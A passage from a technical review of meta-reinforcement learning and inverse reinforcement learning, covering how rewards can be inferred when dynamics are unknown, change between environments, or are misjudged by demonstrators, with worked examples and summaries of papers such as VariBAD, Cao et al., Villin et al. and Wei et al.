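Both heads use the same $m$, so the model can represent any link between dynamics and rewards that the training tasks contain, without anyone having to write down $P(R \mid T)$. If the tasks were lawns and the owners of soft lawns usually minded driving on the grass, a spinning wheel would shift $q(m)$ towards tasks with soft ground, and the reward head would predict a penalty for driving there. But every task in VariBAD has the same states and actions, as do the tasks for HOT-GP's learned covariance, so these methods don't address the case where one world model's states describe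 heat fluid and another's describe molecules. The learned vector can also be hard to interpret, which is Arbital's second difficulty. The designers may know what they mean by "the owner minds" but be unable to find it in $m$.

In the published tests of VariBAD, Zintgraf and colleagues used four simulated walking and running tasks. Three varied the rewarded direction or speed, and the fourth varied the walker's physical parameters. No task varied both, so there was no correlation between rewards and dynamics for VariBAD to learn.

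In the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, which also lets one hidden parameter determine both, the link does all the work. Their belief update uses only states and actions:

$$b'(\varphi) \propto b(\varphi)\, P(s' \mid s, \varphi, a),$$

where $b$ is the belief about the parameter $\varphi$. Rewards don't enter. The agent can learn about the reward only through parameters that also affect transitions, and if two parameter values differ only in their rewards, its belief never separates them.

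*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) introduces GLiBRL, a recent successor to VariBAD that goes back to independent priors on the transition and reward parameters, $p(\theta_T)\,p(\theta_R)$. A surprising transition can therefore change the estimate of $\theta_T$ but not that of $\theta_R$, which changes only when the agent observes rewards. Neural networks turn the raw data into features, and predictions are linear in the parameters, so GLiBRL can compute posteriors exactly where VariBAD approximates them. For example, suppose the reward is a feature $c$ times $\theta_R$ plus noise with variance 1, and the prior on $\theta_R$ has mean 0 and precision 1. After one observation with $c = 2$ and a reward of 3, the posterior precision is $1 + 2^2 = 5$ and the posterior mean is $2 \times 3 / 5 = 1.2$.

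GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate of the methods compared, including VariBAD, on two sets of robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which both transitions and rewards differ between tasks. On the smaller set, an older method, MAML, had a slightly better average rank per task (2.25 against 2.50). These results don't show that correlation is unimportant, since GLiBRL and VariBAD use different inference methods, and You and Kurniawati didn't test a version with a joint prior. The independence assumption also restricts the agent's predictions more than its actions, because GLiBRL's policy network receives both sets of posterior means and trains on the true rewards. If soft ground and protective owners went together in training, the policy could learn to avoid soft lawns even though the belief about the reward hadn't changed.

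Another method, SimBelief, looks for what tasks have in common in a learned, abstract state space. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this helps the agent recognize similar tasks early in training. The abstraction can drop details that matter for a particular task, so SimBelief also keeps a belief about the specific task and penalizes the abstract belief for diverging from it. A reward defined only on abstract states would carry the same risk as the thermometer reading, because whatever the abstraction omits can't affect what the agent values.

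A learned prior can be wrong if the sample of training tasks is too small or comes from the wrong population. The smaller MetaWorld set has ten training tasks. With ten lawns, five of them soft, an estimate of how often the owners of soft lawns mind would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points if the true share were 80%. Even if the robot learned the 80% figure accurately in one town, it could move to another where rain makes the lawns soft and half of all owners mind, whether or not their lawn is soft. One spin of the wheels would still make it 80% sure that the owner minds, when the right figure is 50%. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that on tasks unlike those in training, VariBAD's belief updates will be wrong and its policy may not be able to use beliefs that did not come up in training, so both may need more training.

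## Inferring a reward from demonstrations when the dynamics are unknown or change

Designers who can't write down a reward function can use IRL to infer one from a person's demonstrations, but what the person does also depends on the dynamics. Here we assume the demonstrator knows the true dynamics (people who misjudge them are a separate problem). The learner may have to estimate the dynamics, or it may know them but need to use the inferred reward in an environment with different dynamics.

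### The softmax choice model

The learner needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. If it assumes only that the demonstrator always takes the best action, its observations rule out very few reward functions. For example, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

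Most of the theory therefore uses a softmax model, in which the demonstrator takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}},\qquad Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows, and $V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$ is the value of a state to a demonstrator who chooses this way. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. With two actions and $\lambda=1$, the demonstrator takes the better one 73% of the time if its $Q$ is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

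Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe two ways to derive this formula. One assumes the demonstrator receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to $\lambda$ times the entropy of the choice. The other, from economics, assumes each action has an extra random payoff at every step, which the demonstrator sees and the learner doesn't. The learner can't infer the scale of the rewards separately from the temperature $\lambda$ by observing behaviour, because doubling both leaves every choice probability the same. The examples below use $\lambda=1$.

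With enough demonstrations, the learner can work out the differences in $Q$ between actions from how often the demonstrator takes each one. But $Q$ combines the immediate reward with the value of later states, and the learner needs the transition function $T$ to separate them.

### What one environment leaves open

Suppose an agent in state A can take action a, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or action b, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. The only action in B is to leave, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. With $\gamma=0.9$, a softmax demonstrator takes action a 73% of the time.

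The learner could explain this behaviour equally well with a different reward function. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and define

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This change is called potential shaping. It pays the agent in advance for reaching a state with a high potential and takes the payment back when the agent leaves. A potential of 10 on B and 0 elsewhere gives the following rewards:

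| | True reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking a in A | 1 | 1 |
| Taking b in A | 0 | 9 |
| Leaving B | 0 | −10 |
| Total value of b if it leads to B | 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Total value of b if it ends the episode | 0 | 9 |

As long as b leads to B, both rewards make a better than b by 1, so they predict the same behaviour. If someone closes B, so that b ends the episode immediately, the true reward still favours a. But under the shaped reward, b is worth 9 and a is worth 1, because the agent receives the bonus for b without the later deduction. A robot that learned the shaped reward would then take b and lose 1 every time.

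Cao and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity is the only one in a single environment. For a given softmax policy $\pi$, the rewards that explain it are exactly those of the form

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. In the example, the true reward corresponds to $v(B)=0$ and the shaped one to $v(B)=-10$. There is one free number per state, as a count confirms. A reward function has $|S||A|$ entries, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers and leaves $|S|$ undetermined. More demonstrations in the same environment can't reduce this number. The formula also contains $T$, so every inferred reward is relative to the dynamics that the learner assumed.

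The simplest choice is $v=0$, which makes the reward the logarithm of the policy. In the example, this gives −0.31 for a and −1.31 for b. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this stand-in gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Here the difference between always taking a and always taking b is 1 under both the stand-in and the true reward. But using this stand-in amounts to assuming that the demonstrator cares only about the current step. It therefore rewards means as if they were ends, like the reward learned in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and can fail when the dynamics change.

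One remedy is to attach the reward to arriving in a state rather than to the action. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that a shaped reward $R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $s'$ is the actual next state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. In the example, the robot would receive 9 for arriving in B, so it would receive nothing for taking b once B was closed. However, the demonstrations don't show whether a reward belongs to the action or to the arrival. Economists often add an assumption instead, such as a reward of zero for some reference action in every state. This picks out a single reward function, which is correct only if the assumption holds.

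### What a second environment adds

A learner that also watches the demonstrator after B has closed can reject the shaped reward. The demonstrator still takes action a 73% of the time, whereas a softmax agent with the shaped reward would take action b 99.97% of the time.

In general, suppose that two demonstrators share one reward function $R(s,a)$ but face different dynamics, $T_1$ and $T_2$. Writing the reward in terms of each policy and setting the two expressions equal gives

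$$\Big[v_1(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)v_1(s')\Big]-\Big[v_2(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)v_2(s')\Big]=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}.$$

Each state-action pair gives one such linear equation, and there are $2|S|$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward. That constant never affects a choice in their setting, where the process never ends. Observing the same environment under two discount factors can also be enough.

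Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for whether two demonstrators' dynamics differ enough to identify the reward. The test uses a matrix formed by placing $I-\gamma T_1$ and $I-\gamma T_2$ side by side for each action, then stacking the results for all actions. The two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2|S|-1$.

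The example has three states if "finished" counts as one, so the required rank is 5. The two environments, with B open and with B closed, give a rank of only 4. They determine how much better action a is than action b, but one could still add a constant to the rewards of both actions in A, because the agent passes through A exactly once in either environment. A third environment in which b leads back to A would determine this constant, since the demonstrator's willingness to return to A would show how good being in A is compared with being finished.

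Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough to fully identify the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. Adding any function of the weather to the reward doesn't change what anybody does. A learner could watch couriers in a hundred towns and still not know how much they dislike rain itself, because nothing they do affects whether it rains. This doesn't matter to a robot that can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which any reward that fits two demonstrators produces optimal behaviour in a particular third environment. Another option is to restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features, which leaves fewer numbers to determine.

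The assumption that environments share $R(s,a)$ can fail when rewards depend on outcomes. For example, if the owner cares only about ruts, the expected reward for driving on the lawn depends on how soft the ground is. In such cases, each environment reveals at most one weighted average of the outcomes' rewards for each state and action, so separating those rewards can take as many environments as there are outcomes.

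Environments that satisfy the rank condition may still be too similar to be useful. Suppose that B stays open in the second environment, but action b fails to reach it 1% of the time and ends the episode instead. The demonstrator would take action a 73.1% of the time under the true reward and 71.3% of the time under the shaped reward. The learner would need more than 2,000 observed choices to distinguish the two rewards with 95% confidence. If b always ends the episode, a single choice of a favours the true reward by about 2,200 to 1. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors can change the rank of a matrix, so a learner that has only estimates of the transition probabilities could mistake the rank of 4 in the example for 5.

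### Choosing which dynamics to observe

Some environments reveal much more about the reward than others, so a learner that can choose where to observe demonstrations should choose informative ones. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner that can design any transition function on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. If the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, choosing greedily is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

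In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study the second situation with noisy demonstrators and a limited budget. They have in mind cases like a robotics laboratory, which can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In each of $n$ rounds, the learner picks one set of dynamics from a finite list and observes $m$ demonstrations by a softmax demonstrator. The learner knows all the dynamics on the list. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to estimate the weights. Its goal is a reward that works across the whole list. Villin and colleagues measure this by the *transfer error*, which is the value lost by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one, under the dynamics on the list where that loss is largest.

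They measure information by the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the reward weights. The curvature in a given direction shows how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond if the weights changed in that direction. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights in directions where the curvature is large, but no number of demonstrations will help where it is zero.

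In the example, the shaped reward adds 9 to b and −10 to leaving B. This changes b's advantage over a by $9-0.9\times10=0$ when b leads to B, and by 9 when b ends the episode. The curvature for this change in reward is the square of the change in advantage times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of taking a. It is therefore zero with B open and about $0.2\times81\approx16$ with B closed.

To decide what to observe next, the learner compares the information that dynamics $T$ would add with the information it already has. Let $\mathcal H_T$ be the matrix of curvatures for $T$, and let $\mathcal H_k$ be the sum of these matrices over the first $k$ rounds. The information gain is

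$$g_k(T)=\max_{u}\frac{u^\top\mathcal H_T\,u}{u^\top\mathcal H_k\,u},$$

where $u$ ranges over the directions that the data so far can identify. A high value means that behaviour under $T$ depends heavily on some feature of the reward about which the learner still knows little. Villin and colleagues prove that the value lost under $T$ is at most this gain times a term that doesn't depend on $T$. The dynamics with the largest gain are thus both the ones where the current reward might fail worst and the ones most worth observing.

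The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so the algorithm starts with a warm-up, cycling through the list until its estimate of them is reliable enough to compute the gains. After that, it always requests a demonstration under the dynamics with the largest estimated gain.

With a long enough warm-up and a limit on the number of demonstrations per round, the transfer error falls in proportion to $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The error in the weights shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, but for a softmax policy close to the optimum, the lost value is roughly proportional to the square of that error. The number of dynamics on the list affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate afterwards, which depends on the number of independent directions that can be identified from the list. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for cycling through the list gets worse in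 proportion to the list's length, since the learner may keep returning to dynamics that provide no new information. For dynamics outside the list, any direction that can't be identified from the listed dynamics adds an error that more demonstrations don't reduce.

The experiments used simulated demonstrators. In one set, each problem had 20 states, 5 actions and a list of 10 randomly generated dynamics. When all the dynamics revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference. The benefit was greatest when some dynamics on the list were much alike and others were isolated. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new dynamics and recorded the worst loss of value (multiplied by 100 here):

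| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one fixed set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions seen under one fixed set | 15.05 | 20.01 |

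In the last two rows, the inferred reward transferred worse than copied behaviour when the demonstrations came from only one set of dynamics. This is striking because people often justify inferring a reward by saying that it should transfer better.

In another experiment, the list contained 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three goals of different value. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the transfer error that cycling through the list reached with 100. The paper's figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. The learner often chose mazes with no reachable goal. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that the reachable cells are all worth the same.

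The fivefold saving came from the version without a warm-up, which the theory doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues set its warm-up to a third of the budget, because the length the theory requires depends on the unknown reward. All the problems were small enough to solve exactly, and the demonstrators followed the softmax model at a known temperature. If the demonstrator departs from the assumed model, the guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is.

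### When the learner has to estimate the dynamics

A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can first estimate them from the transitions in the demonstrations, then infer the reward as if the estimate were correct. But a competent demonstrator mostly takes good actions in good states, so the demonstrations provide little evidence about what other actions do. The learner needs that evidence to infer the reward, because it has to explain why the demonstrator avoided those actions.

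Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate both at once. The probability of a demonstration, apart from its starting state, is

$$\prod_t \pi_{R,T}(a_t\mid s_t)\;T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The two-stage method uses only the second factor to estimate $T$. But $T$ also appears in the first factor, because the demonstrator chose each action with its consequences in mind. These choices are therefore evidence about the dynamics, including the effects of actions the demonstrator never took.

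A walker wants to reach a hut worth 10. The road gets there safely, but the delay reduces its value to 5. The forest route is quicker, but the walker may get lost and receive nothing. The learner thinks the chance of getting through the forest is equally likely to be 80% or 30%, and it knows that the walker knows which. If the chance is 80%, the forest route is worth 8, and a softmax walker takes the road only 5% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the forest route is worth 3, and the walker takes the road 88% of the time. After seeing the walker take the road once, the learner raises its probability that the chance is 30% from 50% to 95%, although it has never seen anyone enter the forest.

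The inference is this strong only because the learner knows the reward. If the walker might dislike forests enough to subtract 5 from the value of crossing one, an easy forest that the walker dislikes would explain the choice just as well as a difficult one that the walker doesn't mind. The learner's beliefs about reward and dynamics then become correlated, as they did when the owner drove the delivery robot round by the path. Seeing the walker repeat this choice would not help the learner tell the two explanations apart.

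Joint estimation therefore works best when the same few unknowns apply in many places. Herman and colleagues tested it on a grid made from a satellite image, where an agent had to cross open ground and forest to reach a goal. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 in the open and 0.3 in the forest. The reward had only two unknown weights, one for the brightness of the image and one for the goal. The dynamics had 45 parameters, covering each of the four moves on each terrain plus staying put. Because these parameters were shared across each terrain, a transition seen in one patch of forest was evidence about every other patch.

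Herman and colleagues' algorithm starts from the dynamics that a two-stage method would use. It computes the softmax policy for the current reward and dynamics, calculates how the probability of the demonstrations would change with each parameter, and adjusts all the parameters together. The policy's sensitivity to a parameter follows a recursive equation similar to the one for $Q$, because a change in the dynamics at one place affects the value of every place that leads there. They proved that repeatedly applying this equation converges to a single solution.

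Herman and colleagues compared joint estimation with a two-stage method based on the same softmax model, and with relative entropy IRL, which doesn't need a transition model. Joint estimation predicted new demonstrations better than either and needed far fewer demonstrations to do well. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately than the two-stage method, which started with the same transition data, so the improvement must have come from the demonstrated actions. When they moved the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image, joint estimation again predicted the demonstrator's behaviour best.

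The test favoured joint estimation in some ways. As the algorithm assumed, the demonstrators followed its choice model exactly and knew the true dynamics. Relative entropy IRL needs samples from a non-expert policy, but none were available, so Herman and colleagues had to generate them from estimated dynamics. The comparison with the two-stage method is fairer because both methods used the same choice model.

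### How a small error in the dynamics becomes a large error in the reward

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct transition function does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. The paper lets the reward $r(s,a,s')$ depend on the next state, so the learner can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the predicted behaviour, as long as the average reward under the assumed dynamics stays the same.

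They illustrate the problem with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for all three landings, while a second gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Both give 1 on average, so we can't use the demonstrator's behaviour to distinguish them. If the ground stops being slippery, moving right gives 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

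A much smaller change in the dynamics can still reverse the sign of the average reward for moving right. Suppose the agent lands on a diagonal 2% of the time during the demonstrations and 1% of the time afterwards. A reward of −3 for landing directly to the right and 197 for landing on a diagonal averages $0.98\times(-3)+0.02\times197=1$ under the old dynamics and $0.99\times(-3)+0.01\times197=-1$ under the new ones. The sign reverses because the learner attributed the value of moving right to a rare accident that is now half as common.

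Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. They show that if two transition functions differ even in a single state, some pair of reward functions gives identical behaviour under one and is at distance 1 under the other.

This leads to their result about learners that assume the wrong dynamics. Suppose the demonstrator acts under $T_2$, the learner assumes $T_1$, and someone then uses the inferred reward under $T_3$. Since $T_1$ and $T_2$ are different, $T_3$ must differ from at least one of them. If $T_3$ differs from $T_2$, two demonstrators with opposite rewards under $T_3$ can behave identically. The learner infers the same reward for both, so its error is 0.5 or more for at least one of them. If $T_3$ differs from $T_1$, two rewards that are opposite under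 $T_3$ can fit the data equally well under the learner's own model, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more from the true reward. An error below 0.5 therefore can't be guaranteed, however close $T_1$ is to $T_2$, and two rewards at a distance of 0.5 are nearly unrelated.

The result holds for strictly optimal demonstrators as well as softmax ones, and an analogous result holds for the discount factor. In the example with states A and B, a potential of 200 on B adds 180 to the reward for taking b and subtracts 200 from the reward for leaving B. These two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, b is worth $180-178=2$ and looks better than a.

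These worst cases depend on large rewards that almost cancel. The smaller the error in the dynamics, the larger those rewards have to be, so a learner can protect itself by treating such large rewards as unlikely. Skalse and Abate note that their framework can do this by considering only a set of likely rewards, such as simple or sparse ones. Villin and colleagues assume a limit on the size of the reward weights, and their bound on the additional error under new dynamics is proportional to the square of that limit. On the slippery grid, if the reward for every landing is between −5 and 5, changing the chance of a diagonal landing from 2% to 1% changes the average reward for moving right by at most 0.1.

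## Inferring a reward from people who misjudge the dynamics

A driver takes a flooded road by the river, although a longer road over the hill is open. Perhaps she doesn't mind driving through water, or perhaps she thought the road was dry. Both explanations predict the same choice, but they imply different things about her preferences.

A person who doesn't know the true dynamics plans with an *internal dynamics model*, her beliefs about what her actions will lead to. If she chooses by the softmax model, her choices depend only on her reward and this internal model. The true dynamics affect only what happens after she chooses. Suppose the hill road gives her a reward of −2 because of the time and fuel it takes, the low road gives 0 if it is dry, and she doesn't discount future rewards. Getting home is worth the same by either road, so we can leave it out.

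| | Doesn't mind water | Thought the road was dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed chance of a flood | 100% | 0% |
| Reward for driving through water | 0 | −10 |
| Expected reward of the low road | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of the hill road | −2 | −2 |
| Probability of taking the low road | 88% | 88% |

The probability a driver assigns to a flood and her loss from one affect her choice only through their product. A driver who thinks a flood has a 10% chance and would lose 10 from it takes the low road 73% of the time, as does one who is certain of the flood and would lose 1. As with the walker who avoided the forest, seeing her choice makes an observer's beliefs about her preferences correlated with their beliefs about her internal model.

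The same substitution is possible in any MDP. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if we replace an internal model $T$ with any other model $T'$, we can keep every choice probability the same by changing the reward to

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T'(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s').$$

The driver who thought the road was dry values being on the flooded road 10 less than being on a dry one, so making her certain of the flood lowers the value of turning onto the low road by 10. The formula adds a reward of 10 for the turn, which cancels this loss, so the result is in effect a driver who doesn't mind water.

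The difference matters for a self-driving car that has learned from her and knows about the flood. If she minds water, taking the low road would lower her reward by 10 instead of 2, so the car should take it only if the probability that she doesn't mind is above 80%. Watching her in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a change in the dynamics affects her choices only if she knows about it.

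### Learning a user's internal model from known rewards

If an observer knows what a person is trying to do, the person's mistakes are evidence about how that person believes the environment works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018, *Where Do You Think You're Going?*) use this idea to learn a user's internal model of the dynamics from tasks with known rewards. They then use the model to infer the user's reward in other tasks, or to correct the user's control inputs.

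The observer can't learn the internal model by fitting it to recorded transitions, because the user may have expected something else to happen. Reddy and colleagues instead look for an internal model that makes the user's actions sensible. For each training task $i$, their algorithm fits a function $Q_i$ that gives the value of each action to the user. All the tasks share one internal model. The algorithm minimizes

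$$-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2.$$

The first term measures how well $\pi_i$, the softmax policy for $Q_i$, fits the observed actions. The second term penalizes $\delta_i$, the difference between $Q_i$ and the value implied by the known reward and the internal model, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With only one training task, the algorithm could explain the user's actions by an internal model in which every action leads to the best state for that task. With several tasks, the same model also has to fit how the user's actions change when the goal moves. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the internal model to outcomes that some action can really produce, as if the user had only mixed up the buttons. This helped when a simulated user mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had varying effects when the confusion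 differed from place to place.

They tested reward inference on a 49-cell grid, with a simulated user who had mixed up the four direction buttons. Standard IRL, which assumes that the user knows the real dynamics, failed to recover the reward, while the two-step method recovered it accurately. A variant of Herman and colleagues' joint estimation did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

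The study with real people tested assistance instead. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three engines to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task with a known reward. After a short practice, each participant played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants.

The candidate internal models were 100 random settings of the game's seven physics parameters. Game speed mattered most, and the best-fitting model was slower than the real game. Players acted as if they underestimated gravity, and they often crashed. The assistant used the learned model to predict where the player expected an input to take the craft, then chose the action whose real outcome was closest to that prediction. Each player's assistant used a model trained on the unassisted play of earlier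 participants.

Players landed significantly more often with assistance and crashed significantly less often ($F(1,11)=109.58$ and $126.33$, with $p<0.0001$ for both). They also rated their agreement with statements about the game from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings for four of them, slightly reworded:

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
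| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| The game did what I intended | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I understood the physics intuitively | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The study provides stronger evidence that the assistance worked than that players held the beliefs the algorithm inferred. The assisted craft flew 30% more slowly on average, and players switched actions more often, taking 84 actions per minute instead of 18. A slower craft may be easier to fly whatever the pilot believes, and the study didn't include an assistant that only slowed it down. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one is too hard to use.

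Economists have applied the same idea to professional tennis. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of how players choose serve direction. The server's reward is easy to specify: 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers can then infer from the choices how each server thinks serve direction affects the chance of winning. They attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs about these chances.

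### Using a prior on the demonstrator's accuracy

Often there are no tasks with known rewards. Wei and colleagues infer the reward and the internal model from the same demonstrations, and use a prior to choose between explanations that fit equally well. Write $\hat T$ for the demonstrator's internal model. After demonstrations $D$, the posterior is

$$P(R,\hat T\mid D)\propto P(R,\hat T)\prod_t\pi_{R,\hat T}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

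The true transition probabilities don't appear, because they are the same whatever the demonstrator wanted or believed. The recorded transitions enter through the prior:

$$P(R,\hat T)\propto\prod_t\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)^{\lambda}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the learner believes the demonstrator to be. (The softmax temperature is a separate parameter and stays at 1.) If $\lambda$ is 0, the learner assumes nothing about this accuracy. If it is large, the learner considers only internal models that would have predicted what happened. At $\lambda=1$, the posterior has the same form as the product that Herman and colleagues maximized.

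In the flood example, suppose that the learner considers two drivers. One thought a flood had a 95% chance and would lose 0.53 from driving through water. The other thought it had a 5% chance and would lose 10. Both expected to lose about 0.5 on the low road, so they choose it equally often. But the road did turn out to be flooded, so the prior favours the first driver by a factor of $(0.95/0.05)^\lambda=19^\lambda$:

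| $\lambda$ | Probability that she expected the flood | Car's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | Hill road |
| 0.1 | 57% | Hill road |
| 0.5 | 81% | Hill road |
| 1 | 95% | Low road |

The learner can't determine the right $\lambda$ from her choices, since both explanations predict them equally well. More such data make the prior stronger, so ten flooded trips at $\lambda=0.1$ have the same effect as one at $\lambda=1$. The stronger prior is reasonable if the same driver made all ten trips, because she would have learned about the flood, but it is a mistake if ten different drivers each encountered the flood for the first time and the learner fits one internal model to all of them.

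Without the prior, the algorithm can make a demonstrated action more likely either by increasing the action's reward or by changing the internal model so that the action leads to better states. It can do the opposite for actions the demonstrator didn't take. Wei and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics.

They illustrated this on a five-by-five grid with a goal in one corner and no diagonal moves. The learner received 100 demonstrations. With $\lambda=0.001$, its internal model often included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, and it spread the inferred reward over distant cells. With $\lambda=0.5$ or 10, it predicted fewer impossible moves and placed the high rewards close to the goal. A two-stage learner also predicted many impossible moves, but in more random directions.

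### Why trusting the demonstrator makes the learner cautious

A large $\lambda$ also makes the learner pessimistic about actions that it hasn't seen. To show this, Wei and colleagues rewrite the average discounted log-probability of the demonstrated actions as

$$\mathbb E_D\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E\big[V_{R,\hat T}(s_0)\big]+\Delta.$$

The first term is the demonstrator's actual return under the inferred reward. The second term subtracts the optimal softmax value of the starting state, computed as if $\hat T$ were the true dynamics. The last term, $\Delta$, depends on how far $\hat T$ is from the true dynamics along the demonstrations.

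A large $\lambda$ makes $\hat T$ accurate along the demonstrations, so $\Delta$ is close to zero. To maximize the rest of the objective, the algorithm has to make the optimal value as low as it can relative to the demonstrator's return. Because $\hat T$ has to stay accurate where the demonstrations show what happens, the algorithm makes $\hat T$ predict bad outcomes everywhere else. The learner then plans using these worst-case dynamics.

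This pessimism also has an intuitive justification. Suppose there is a third way home, a farm track that the driver never uses. If she knows the area well, the track is probably bad, or she would have used it. But if she has never heard of the track, her not using it is no evidence of how good it is. The argument for caution therefore depends on the demonstrator being well informed.

Wei and colleagues also bound how far the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ can fall short of the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ in the real environment:

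$$|J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma(C+1)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon_T}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, including the softmax model's bonus for randomness, and $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of each step's contribution to $J$. The error $\epsilon_\pi$ is high when the learner's policy gives the demonstrated actions a low probability, and $\epsilon_T$ is the average divergence of the internal model from the true dynamics along the demonstrations. The constant $C$ bounds how much more often the learner visits any state-action pair than the demonstrator does.

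The bound grows faster with the planning horizon for errors in the dynamics than for errors in the policy. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ for policy errors is 100, and its square, the factor for dynamics errors, is 10,000. Because of the square root, the dynamics error must fall by a factor of 100 to make its term 10 times smaller. The bound is loose even for quite accurate models. With $\gamma=0.9$, $C=1$, $R_{\max}=1$ and a divergence of only 0.005, the second term is 18, while no two policies can differ by more than 20.

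In the MuJoCo simulator, Wei and colleagues tested a general version of their method and a simpler version for large $\lambda$. They used three robots, with three sets of recorded transitions for each, and gave the learner ten expert demonstrations. Their methods did better than the earlier algorithms in six of the nine settings and were very close to the best in two more. In the last setting, the recorded transitions covered little of the expert's behaviour, and Wei and colleagues suspect that their method was too conservative. The general version beat the simpler one in seven settings but was less stable in training.

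These experiments show that trusting the demonstrator can produce a good policy when the demonstrator is an expert. They don't test whether the method can recover a demonstrator's false belief, and Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

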